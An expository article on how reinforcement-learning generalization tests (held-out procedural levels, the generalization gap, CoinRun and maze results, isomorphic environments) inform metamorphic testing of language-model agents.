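# Procedural levels, recolored observations and relabeled actions: what reinforcement-learning generalization tests show about testing language-model agents

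## Agents, levels and metamorphic tests: the basic ideas

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. In the mid-2010s researchers combined this method with deep neural networks, and the resulting systems learned to play video games from the screen image alone. A system could score highly either by learning a skill that works throughout the game or by memorizing what to do in the particular levels it practised on. From about 2017, researchers tested which it had done by generating new levels, recoloring the screen, scrambling the observations or reassigning the controls.

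Software engineers separately developed metamorphic testing for programs whose outputs are hard to check. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as expected. Evaluators now apply the technique to language-model agents, language models that carry out tasks in software by running commands, editing files or calling other programs. Reinforcement-learning generalization tests and metamorphic tests both measure whether an agent still succeeds after something around it changes.

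### An agent in a maze

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) uses a maze game called RandomMazes as one environment. Each maze is a square grid with sides of 3 to 25 cells, and each cell holds a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent.

The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next. In a maze, it consists of the layout of the walls and the positions of the goal and the agent. The *observation* is the information about the state that the agent receives. In RandomMazes, this is the nine-by-nine patch of cells around the agent, so the agent can't see most of a large maze. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. We assume that the agent gets 1 for reaching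 the goal and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time (500 steps in RandomMazes). The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

The *policy*, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to turn an observation into an action. It may always choose the same action for a given observation, or it may assign probabilities to the four moves and draw one. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters to increase the average return. An agent whose parameters no longer change is *frozen*, and its performance on a maze reflects what it learned in training.

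A *level* is one concrete instance of the environment, in this case one maze. A program lays out the walls using a random-number generator, and producing levels this way is called *procedural generation*. The *seed*, the number that starts the generator, determines the maze, so seed 17 always yields the same maze and seed 18 yields a different one. For CoinRun, a platform game in which the character runs past obstacles to a coin, Cobbe and colleagues could draw on 2³² seeds, a little over four billion.

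Two policies can both reach the goal in maze 17. One replays a stored list of moves (right, right, up, and so on) that happens to fit this maze. The other follows the left-hand wall, which leads to the goal in any maze without loops if time allows. Both get the same return, so a tester who looks only at maze 17 cannot distinguish them, but on maze 18 the first policy runs into a wall.

### Why early researchers tested on the training levels

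For years, researchers nevertheless usually tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. The main benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, which presents dozens of Atari 2600 games to learning agents. The paper that introduced it, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), prescribed 5,000 training episodes on a game followed by 500 evaluation episodes, without learning, on the same game. The researchers tuned their algorithms' settings on five training games and then ran the finished algorithms on the others, but each agent trained from scratch on the game in which they scored it. This split guarded against algorithms that suited only the five training games, but not against agents that memorized the game they were scored on.

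This was less careless than it looks in hindsight, because researchers were studying the learning algorithm. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a traditional goal of the field as agents that continually improve as they obtain more data. For that goal, a learning curve on a single game shows well enough how fast and how far an agent improves. But the paper also points out that the Atari console had no source of randomness, and that in the original platform each game always started in the same state, so the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore reach a high score by memorizing a good sequence of actions, without looking at the screen.

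Atari games were also hard to use for testing generalization because they differ so much that skill in one need not help in another. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that research in the field tended to "train on the test set". They assembled 58 levels from three similar *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and set 11 aside for testing, though the rules still allowed the agent a million time steps of practice on each test level. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents struggled to generalize from so few hand-made levels, and progress was hard to measure. CoinRun addressed this concern with large generated sets of training and test levels.

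### The generalization gap

With separate training and test levels, researchers could put a number on the difference. In words, the *generalization gap* is the agent's average return on the levels it trained on, minus the return one would expect from it over the whole distribution of levels. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write θ for whatever picks out a level (a seed, for instance), Θ for the distribution from which the levels come, and R_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. For n training levels θ₁, …, θₙ the gap is then

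$$
\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi)}_{\text{mean return on the training levels}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\left[R_{\theta}(\pi)\right]}_{\text{expected return over all levels}}
$$

and Irpan and Song take the expectation of this difference, because another draw of n training levels would have produced a somewhat different policy and a different number.

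Suppose an agent trains on four mazes. A researcher then freezes it and runs it 100 times on each maze, and it reaches the goal 100, 98, 96 and 90 times. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the mean returns are 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, which average 0.96. Nobody can run the agent on all possible mazes, so the researcher estimates the second term from *held-out levels*, which are levels not used in training. She runs one episode on each of 1,000 mazes generated from new seeds, and the agent reaches the goal in 610 of them. The estimate is therefore 0.61, with a sampling error of about ±0.03, and the gap is 0.96 − 0.61 = 0.35.

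A large gap means that much of the success depended on the particular training mazes. The agent here also learned something that carried over, since it solved 61 percent of mazes it had not trained on. A small gap does not show that an agent is good, since one that moves at random and finds the goal in 5 percent of all mazes, old or new, has a gap of 0. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and recommend the return on test levels as the first measure, with the gap as a supplement. If a second agent scores 0.70 on its four training mazes and 0.66 on new ones, its gap is 0.04, against 0.35 for the first agent. The better reason to prefer it, though, is its higher score on new mazes, 0.66 against 0.61. Kirk and colleagues also note that the gap is always 0 when the training and test levels are identical,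 which is why the Atari protocol could never have revealed one.

What counts as memorization also depends on the distribution Θ. Irpan and Song distinguish a policy that does well on a limited number of seeds and fails on all others from one that does well on every seed of one game and fails on similar games. They regard both as valid generalization problems. A maze agent with a gap of 0 over ordinary mazes may still fail when the walls change color, because the generator never produced walls of another color.

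### Metamorphic testing and the oracle problem

In the maze, checking success is easy because the agent has either reached the goal or not. Software testers often have no such simple check. A *test oracle* is a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct, and the *oracle problem* arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large road network. If it prints a route of 412 kilometers, checking every alternative to confirm that none is shorter is impractical, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

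*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the usual remedy. If every road runs in both directions, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. The tester therefore runs the program again with start and destination swapped. If it now prints a different distance, such as 405 kilometers, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the true distance.

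*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) introduces the idea with an even simpler example, the fact that a number and its negative have the same square. Suppose a program meant to compute squares mistakenly multiplies x by the absolute value of x. It returns 49 for 7 and −49 for −7. These results should be equal, so a tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing that 49 is the right answer. But a faulty program that simply returns the absolute value gives 7 for both inputs and passes. The rule is a necessary condition for correctness, so breaking it proves a fault, but satisfying it is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

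Such a rule is a *metamorphic relation*. A review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, defines it as a necessary property of the intended function that connects two or more inputs with their outputs. The original input (7, or the route from A to B) is the source input, and the input derived from it is the follow-up input. The outputs need not be equal. For example, if someone narrows a database search from "red or blue" to "red", the new results should be a subset of the old ones.

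The 1998 paper by Chen, Cheung and Yiu also aimed to get more out of passed tests, which testers generally set aside as uninformative. This aim bears directly on memorization. One of the paper's examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the range in which the number can lie. The program mistakenly skips one entry whenever it continues in the upper half, but it still correctly reports that 25 is at position 6. The paper's method is to search next for the neighbors of the number just found, and the program reports that 18 and 40 are not in the list. These errors show that a faulty procedure produced the correct first answer.

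### Agents that work in software

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. A *language-model agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop, for example a command line, a web browser or a programming interface. A surrounding program gives the model a description of the task and a list of the tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call and appends the result to the text, from which the model produces its next call. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit.

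*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes a task for such an agent by four items: the description, the initial state of the system, the available tools, and a check that compares the final state with the initial one and returns 1 or 0. In a flight-booking task, the check looks up whether the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. The terms used for the maze fit this setting fairly well. File contents and command outputs are the observations, and tool calls are the actions. The policy is the model together with its instructions and the surrounding program. An attempt is an episode, and the starting state with its task and check corresponds to a level. The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a test, so the agent is frozen, although the growing text serves as its memory within the episode.

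A metamorphic test of such an agent might use a software project that keeps its invoice code in a folder called `billing`, where the agent's task is to correct a function that rounds the totals wrongly. The tester copies the project, renames the folder to `ledger`, and updates every reference to it in the code, the configuration files and the task description. The repair is the same in both copies. After both runs, the tester changes `ledger` back to `billing` in the second copy. The two projects should then be in the same final state for the purposes of the check, with correct totals and everything else working as before. The agent may have opened different files or worded the correction differently. Gupta's metamorphic relations likewise compare end states and disregard the text and the intermediate steps.

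*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes rewriting a whole project without changing its behavior, for example by renaming local variables or by negating a condition and swapping its two branches. The rewriting doesn't change the test files, so the same tests check for success before and after. If a folder is renamed, the tester also has to update the tests, because they refer to the folder.

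For open-ended tasks, where nobody can write such a check, metamorphic relations help with the oracle problem in the classical way, and *AgentAssay* (2026) introduces them for agents for that reason. The `billing` example has an oracle, and the tester does the second run for the reason given in 1998, which is to learn what kind of procedure produced the first run's success. Chen, Kuo and colleagues stress that the method is useful with or without an oracle.

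Suppose the agent repairs the function in `billing` and fails in `ledger`. It may have memorized the original, since the project may be public and the model's training text may have contained both the faulty function and its correction. But the tester may also have missed a reference, so that the change was not harmless, or the name `ledger` may have led the agent to look in the wrong place. The failure may also be due to chance, since a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. A programmer can find the line that contains the fault in the number-search program, but the cause of a language model's failure, Terragni observes, may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

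The maze researcher chose the training seeds, so she knows which mazes the agent has seen and can compute both terms of the gap. But developers of language models seldom publish a full list of their training data, and without one a tester cannot say which tasks belong in the first term.

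## Which changes should leave an agent's success unchanged

If a tester renames the folder `billing` to `ledger`, she expects a competent agent to repair the invoice code in both versions. If she instead swaps the names of two commands, so that `read_file` now erases the file, she has again changed only names, but she can no longer expect the agent to succeed. Two conditions from reinforcement-learning theory help explain the difference. The first is that the two environments are the same task under different names, the second is that a single policy could be optimal in both, and either can hold without the other.

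### Families of environments

The theory describes an environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule that gives the reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A single maze is one such process, and a generalization test needs a family of them.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined such a family with websites in mind. A visitor's reaction to a page depends on factors such as age, location and device, which the site may not know but which stay the same throughout the visit. Hallak and colleagues call these fixed influences the *context*. A *contextual Markov decision process* consists of a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function that assigns to each context c its own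 Markov decision process over S and A, with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The environment picks c at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end.

The θ in the formula for the generalization gap is a context, which in the maze game is the seed. Kirk and colleagues describe each generalization test as a choice of training contexts and testing contexts, and sort environments by what the context changes. It can change the states (where the walls are), the observations (what color the walls are), the transitions (how strong gravity is, or what a button does) or the reward (which object earns a reward). Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the states, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the transitions, and most vary more than one of these. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

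### One policy for every environment

Irpan and Song argue that in any generalization test, at least one policy must be optimal in every environment used for training, validation and testing. They call this the *principle of unchanged optimality* and support it by comparison with image classification. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone mirrors or brightens it, and no picture has both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label. Some function therefore always labels every picture correctly, and the only difficulty is learning it. In reinforcement learning, a policy that is optimal in every environment may not exist, because two environments can present the same observation but require different actions.

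The principle holds for seeds. If only the starting state of an environment is random, one can treat each seed as a separate environment with a fixed start, and a policy that is optimal for the random environment is also optimal for each seed. The principle also holds for the random textures in CoinRun, which don't affect the best move.

Irpan and Song's main example of a violation is hidden gravity. In many tasks with simulated robots, the agent observes the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which the agent cannot infer from a single observation. Suppose the robot, in a certain posture, needs a force of 2 under weak gravity and 6 under strong gravity. A *memoryless* policy, which uses only the current observation, must treat both situations alike. If it applies 2, it fails under strong gravity, and if it applies 4, it is wrong in both. Irpan and Song grant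 that the policy with the highest average return over all gravities may be good enough for someone who wants a robust controller, but it is not optimal for each gravity separately.

When an agent trains on only a few gravities, the best policy for the training set is fitted to those values. Adding more gravities pushes training toward a compromise policy that performs poorly. Irpan and Song conclude that such a test is closer to a memorization benchmark, because the policy that does best in training is not the one the researcher wants. A drop in performance on new gravities may then be due to missing information, in which case even a flawless learning algorithm could not avoid it.

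The researcher can supply the missing information by adding the value of gravity to the observation or by letting the policy use its history, since two successive velocities reveal the acceleration. Irpan and Song cite a robot controller with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. After the controller was trained under varied physics, that state encoded the hidden parameters. Irpan and Song's informal rule is that a policy should receive all the information it needs to predict the optimal action.

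### Environments that differ only in their names

Two environments are *isomorphic* if they become identical once states and actions are renamed consistently. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R(s, a) for the expected reward, with P′ and R′ for the other environment. The renaming consists of a map f from states to states and, for each state s, a map g_s from actions to actions. Each map pairs items one to one and leaves none over. The two conditions are

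$$
P'\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R'\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big) = R(s, a)
$$

for all states and actions. In words, a renamed action taken in a renamed state leads to the renamed next states with the same probabilities, and it earns the same reward.

It follows that the best achievable return is the same in both environments. The proof works backward from the end of an episode. Let V_k(s) be the best expected return from state s with k steps left, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With no steps left, the value is 0 in both environments. Now suppose that V_k(s) = V′_k(f(s)) for every state. With one more step, the value of taking action a first is

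$$
R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \;=\; R'\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big)\, V'_k\big(f(s')\big).
$$

The right-hand side is the value of taking the renamed action in the renamed state. Since g_s pairs the actions one to one, the largest value over all actions is the same, so V_{k+1}(s) = V′_{k+1}(f(s)). By induction, the values are equal for any finite number of steps, and because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, they are also equal for an unlimited number. An action is therefore best in s exactly when its renamed counterpart is best in f(s), so the optimal policy of the second environment is the optimal policy of the first with its states and actions renamed. If the starting states also correspond, the expected returns from the start are equal.

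*Approximate Homomorphisms*, by Ravindran and Barto, uses a more general map, the *homomorphism*, which may merge several states into one. Its example is a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Moving east from cell A and moving north from its mirror image B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal, so a smaller grid can represent A and B by a single cell. The probability of reaching a merged state is the sum of the probabilities of reaching its members. Ravindran and Barto had shown earlier that a homomorphism preserves optimal values and that an optimal policy for the small grid translates back into one for the large grid. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that merges no states.

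It can be hard to recognize that two existing environments are isomorphic. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that finding a process's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, a problem with no known polynomial-time solution. A tester who makes the second environment by renaming parts of the first doesn't need to search, because she already knows the renaming.

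Mazes 17 and 18 generally aren't isomorphic, since the goal may be ten steps away in one and thirty in the other, but a policy that finds the shortest way through any visible maze is optimal in both. Conversely, two environments can be isomorphic without sharing an optimal policy, even if each has only two buttons. Before giving an example, we distinguish two ways in which behavior can be "the same" after a change.

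### The same action, or the renamed one

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, distinguish invariance from equivariance. Let L be a change to the input of a function h. The function is *invariant* if h(L[x]) = h(x), meaning that the output stays as it was. It is *equivariant* if h(L[x]) = K[h(x)] for some corresponding change K of the output.

If someone paints the maze walls green, a good policy is invariant and still turns left where it turned left before. If someone mirrors the scene, a good policy is equivariant and mirrors its actions too. Van der Pol and colleagues use the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where a pole falling to the right requires the mirror image of the strategy for a pole falling to the left. If an equivariant policy pushes right with probability 0.9 and left with 0.1 when the pole leans right, it pushes left with probability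 0.9 and right with 0.1 in the mirrored state. An invariant policy would keep pushing right, and the pole would fall.

Mirroring is an isomorphism between the cart-and-pole environment and itself. For such symmetries, van der Pol and colleagues proved that the optimal policy obtained from the reduced problem is equivariant. They then built networks in which the symmetry holds by construction, so the networks don't have to learn the mirrored half of the problem from experience. These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on the pole task, a grid world and the video game Pong.

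In the `ledger` copy of the software project, the agent must open the files in `ledger` that correspond to those in `billing`. Its actions should change to match the new names (equivariance), while its success should stay the same (invariance). Comparing success is a better test than comparing actions, because an optimal policy need not be equivariant in every detail. If two routes to the goal are equally short, an agent that always takes the northern one is optimal in both the original and the mirrored maze, but it would fail a test that required mirrored moves.

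### Two buttons

An agent faces a locked door with two identical buttons and may press one of them once. Pressing the left button opens the door and earns a reward of 1, while the right button does nothing. After training, the agent always presses left. The researcher then freezes the agent, swaps the buttons' wiring and tests it again without telling it about the change. The agent presses left and earns 0.

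The two environments are isomorphic because exchanging "left" and "right", with the states unchanged, makes their transitions and rewards match. The best achievable return is 1 in both, and the optimal policy for the new wiring is the old one with its actions renamed, which means pressing right. A large drop in performance on what is provably the same task might look like strong evidence of memorization.

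An agent's failure after the buttons are swapped is no evidence about what it learned. If a policy presses left with probability p, its expected return is p on the original wiring and 1 − p on the swapped one. An agent that gets 1 on the original must therefore get 0 after the swap. Pressing at random guarantees 0.5 on both wirings, and no policy can guarantee more. The principle of unchanged optimality fails here, as it did for hidden gravity, because the observation is the same in both cases but the optimal actions differ.

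There are two ways to make the test fair. The first is to label the correct button by putting a picture of a door above it and moving the picture along with the wire. The policy "press the button under the picture" now gets 1 on both wirings, while "press left" still gets 1 and then 0. The drop is now informative because another policy would have avoided it, and the agent's success evidently depended on the button's position. The drop doesn't show that the agent cannot use labels, however. If the picture was always on the left during training, both policies earned the same reward, so training did not favor the one that uses the picture. To test whether an agent can use labels, a researcher has to vary their position in training and then test the agent on a panel it hasn't seen.

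The other way is to let the agent try. Suppose it may press twice, and the door counts as opened if either press works. An agent that presses left, sees that the door stays shut and then presses right scores 1 on both wirings. This takes memory, because a failed press leaves the door looking the same. A memoryless policy that always presses left will press left both times. Freezing an agent leaves this memory intact. Kirk and colleagues likewise rule out further training on the test environments but allow a policy to use its whole history within an episode. A language-model agent uses that history through its growing text.

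If each press reduces the reward by 0.1, however, an agent that tries left first gets 0.9 on the original wiring and 0.8 on the swapped one. An agent that knew the wiring would get 0.9 on both. Hallak and colleagues point out that, with hidden contexts in general, an agent is certain to incur some loss in each episode until it has identified the context. A tester should therefore compare the agent's 0.8 with what an agent that doesn't know the wiring could achieve, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 is not a sign of memorization.

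| Agent | What the test allows | Return, original wiring | Return, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always presses left | One press, no label | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen, presses at random | One press, no label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frozen, always presses left | One press, label | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen, follows the label | One press, label | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen, tries left and then right | Two free presses, memory | 1 | 1 |
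| Trained afresh on the wiring in question | One press, no label | 1 | 1 |

### Frozen agents and fresh learners

In the last row of the table, the researcher instead discards the trained agent and trains a new one, starting from random parameters, on the swapped wiring. The new agent tries both buttons, learns that the right-hand one gives the reward, and ends with a return of 1. If the learning method has no built-in preference for either side, it will on average learn the swapped wiring as quickly as the original.

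A fresh learner's score is evidence about the learning method, while a frozen agent's score is evidence about one policy. If a fresh learner succeeds on the swapped buttons, the task is still solvable, but this doesn't show whether the earlier agent had memorized anything. Some designs fall between the two, such as the *Sonic* benchmark, which lets agents practice on the test levels. A good score there may reflect what the agent learned in training, what it learned during that practice, or both.

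An isomorphism guarantees equal optimal values but not equal ease of learning. Many image-processing networks are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filter at every position, which builds in the assumption that neighboring pixels are related. If a researcher scrambles the pixels in one fixed way, the environment stays isomorphic to the original, but that assumption no longer helps, and a network trained from scratch may take longer to learn. Researchers who shuffle inputs have to allow for this possible slowdown.

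### A color that pays and a name that means something

Recoloring, the standard example of a harmless change, is harmless for the maze walls but may not be when an object's color indicates its reward. Suppose an agent has learned to collect red gems in a game where the red gem gives a reward of 1 and the blue gem gives 0. The tester can change the colors in three ways.

She may swap the colors on the screen but leave the rewards attached to the underlying gems, so that the blue gem now gives the reward. As in the two-button case, the environments are isomorphic but the frozen agent fails, and its failure is uninformative because the same picture requires opposite choices in the two versions. If she instead swaps the colors and lets the reward follow the color, the red gem still gives the reward and only the positions have changed. The test is then fair, because collecting red gems is optimal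 in both versions.

The most awkward variant replaces red with a green that never occurred in training, and the green gem gives the reward. This satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, since the policy "collect red or green gems" is optimal in both training and testing. But nothing in the agent's training or in the picture indicates that green gems are rewarded and blue ones aren't. More generally, whenever the test observations are all new and each one determines the best action, one can combine an optimal policy for training with an optimal policy for testing. The principle then holds trivially, so it can rule out unfair tests but can't show that a test is fair. Irpan and Song consider only training and test environments drawn from the same distribution, where a color that matters in testing would normally also appear in training if there are enough levels. Kirk and colleagues,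 who also consider tests outside the training distribution, note that one can easily construct families of environments in which generalization to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them.

Tool names raise a similar problem, but an action in a video game is just a number with no meaning outside the game. Names such as `read_file` and `delete_file` appear often in a language model's training text, usually for tools that do what the names suggest. The name is therefore part of the information the agent uses to choose an action.

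Suppose the tester renames `read_file` to `tool_7` and `delete_file` to `tool_8` but keeps the descriptions of what each does. The test is fair because the agent can still read the descriptions. If she removes them as well, the agent has to find out what each tool does by trying it. A wrong press does little harm in the room with the door, but here a wrong first try deletes the file and may make the task impossible. If she swaps the two original names without telling the agent, the task is still isomorphic to the original, because an agent that knew about the swap could do everything it did before. The frozen agent will probably destroy the file. That would show that it relies on the usual meanings of names, as anyone who writes software wants it to, but not whether it had memorized the task.

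A metamorphic relation for renaming is therefore defensible if the renaming is consistent everywhere and the agent can learn the new names before making an irreversible mistake. Changing `billing` to `ledger` meets both conditions, since the task description uses the new name and a file listing shows it. Even then, a tester needs controls to tell whether memorization or something else caused a drop in success.

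### What the theory leaves informal

Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality is informal, and whether it holds depends on choices it leaves open. One is which policies to consider. If gravity differs between environments and the agent can't observe it, the principle fails for memoryless policies but fails much less, or not at all, for policies that can use their history. Irpan and Song point out that each way of supplying the missing information creates a different set of possible policies, so their results are hard to compare. Another choice is which randomness separates environments and which occurs within a single environment. Irpan and Song treat a random seed as a context, whereas Kirk and colleagues don't automatically do so for environments with random transitions, since nobody can fix the outcome of chance outside a simulator.

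The principle also concerns only whether a common optimal policy exists, and an agent may have no reason or no practical way to learn it. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the agent has no reason to learn it. The agent moves on a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. In each of four training tasks it starts on a different arm, in front of a different background color. A policy that ignores the color is optimal in all four tasks. But along the shortest paths each color goes with exactly one correct move, so a policy that chooses the move by color does equally well in training. A standard agent trained mainly on those paths failed when the background had a new color. An agent that first wandered in each episode, and so saw every color on every arm, generalized to new colors.

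Wandering provides only limited evidence, though. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from a training start. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in any test that starts from a reachable state. Weltevrede and colleagues note that this holds even if the policy has completely overfitted to those states. So even when a test uses new starting positions and satisfies the principle, an agent may be able to pass it purely by memorization.

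Irpan and Song use cryptography to construct a test that meets the principle but gives agents no practical way to learn the optimal policy. Each state is a string of m bits, which the agent sees only after a fixed scrambling that is practically impossible to undo. The agent knows the target string and has to choose the action that leads there. The optimal policy undoes the scrambling, but learning it would take a number of samples that grows faster than any power of m. An agent can still score well in training by memorizing which actions worked after which opening observation, but every feasible agent would fail on new seeds.

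Finally, the theorems about isomorphic environments assume an exact match, which real changes often miss. A longer folder name takes up more of the text that a language model can process, and a renamed command may run slightly slower. Ravindran and Barto have a bound for approximate matches. Let K_r be the largest difference in expected reward between an action and its counterpart, K_p the largest total difference in their transition probabilities, and δ the range of the rewards. Then a policy that is optimal in the approximate model and translated back loses at most

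$$
\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)
$$

compared with the true optimum. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and agree exactly, while 1 percent of the probability goes to a different next state, so that K_p is 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, which suits tasks of a hundred steps or so, the bound is 198 out of a possible 100 and guarantees nothing. The true loss may be far smaller, even zero, because a policy stays optimal as long as the ranking of its actions doesn't change. But on long tasks a tester who has changed the environment only slightly can't deduce from the theory that success should stay the same, and has to check it by experiment.

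## Training on some levels and testing on others

Many later tests on held-out levels follow the design of CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure generalization.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right. Chasms, saws and pacing enemies lie between them, all of which kill the character. The coin is the only reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps, and a good player takes the coin in 50 to 500. To make a level, the program draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the sections and the frequency of obstacles.

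The agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels centered on the character. A single image doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which the agent needs to know to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares in a corner of the image to encode the speed.

They trained nine agents. Eight used fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. Since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the agent with 100 levels played each one an average of at least 2,500 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one an average of at least 16 times. The ninth agent played about two million different levels.

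The researchers then froze the agents and tested them on the training levels and on new ones, measuring each score over 10,000 episodes. They ran the experiment five times, generating new training sets each time. They ran it with each of two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers from earlier Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

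| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 points. Cobbe and colleagues describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The deeper network needs far fewer levels, with a gap of 1.8 points at 4,000 compared with 11.8 for the small network. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as on the game. The deeper network fits 500 training levels more completely than the small one and still solves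 more new levels, so its greater capacity to memorize did not make it generalize worse.

Solving 67 percent of new levels is weaker evidence of generalization than it first appears, because some CoinRun levels are easy enough to finish without looking. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that an agent trained on a later version of the game with its observations masked out earned about 5 of 10 possible points. Since the coin is the only reward, that agent must have solved about half the levels. The comparison with 67 percent is rough because the later version differs in some details.

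Cobbe and colleagues also tried to shrink the gap when training on 500 levels, using methods from image classification. It helped to penalize large network weights, randomly switch off parts of the network, normalize its internal signals, or cover parts of the image with colored rectangles. Taking random actions during training also helped. Combining several of the image-classification methods was only slightly better than using the best one alone, and the researchers suspect that these methods address similar causes.

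### Why training rewards knowledge of the level

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why agents overfit to their training levels in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A generated level always responds in the same way to the same sequence of actions. They compare a human player "speed-running" a level she knows by heart, who can jump before a hazard appears on the screen, with a first-time player, who has to move cautiously enough to react to whatever comes. The speed-runner does better on that level, and an agent that trains on a fixed set of levels can earn more reward by playing as she does.

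Write V^I(π) for the average return of policy π on the training set I, and V(π) for its average return over all levels. Let π^I be the best policy on the training set among those that may work out which level they are on. Let π* be the best policy over all levels, which uses only its estimate of the current state. Bertran and colleagues prove that

$$
V^{I}(\pi^{I}) \;\ge\; V^{I}(\pi^{*}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\pi^{*}) \;\ge\; V(\pi^{I}).
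$$

The policy that recognizes levels does at least as well in training and at most as well on levels in general. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$
V^{I}(\pi^{I}) - V(\pi^{I}) \;\ge\; V^{I}(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi^{*}).
$$

The left side is the generalization gap of the policy that recognizes levels, and the right side is the gap of the general policy. The general policy doesn't depend on which levels are in the training set, so its gap is 0 on average over randomly drawn sets. The average gap of the policy that recognizes levels is therefore 0 or more. With enough training levels, the difference between the two gaps disappears, because a very large set behaves like the game as a whole.

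An agent can recognize a level by its background or by its layout, for example if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Hiding the background therefore doesn't stop the agent from recognizing levels. An agent that sees only part of the state needs its memory of past observations to work out the rest, and it can use the same memory to identify the level. The inequalities concern the best possible policies, though, and a network may learn a quite different policy, as the two columns of CoinRun scores on new levels show.

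### Mazes, and sixteen games at once

RandomMazes requires this kind of memory, because the agent sees only the cells around it. Cobbe and colleagues gave the agent a recurrent network and again trained it for 256 million steps. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92 percent of those and 68 percent of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99.2 percent of the training mazes and 87.5 percent of new ones. A sizable gap remained at 20,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000.

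A new seed doesn't always produce a new maze. The smallest mazes are three cells by three, which allows few layouts, so a held-out seed may well reproduce a maze from the training set. So the gap on mazes that weren't in the training set is, if anything, a little larger than the reported one.

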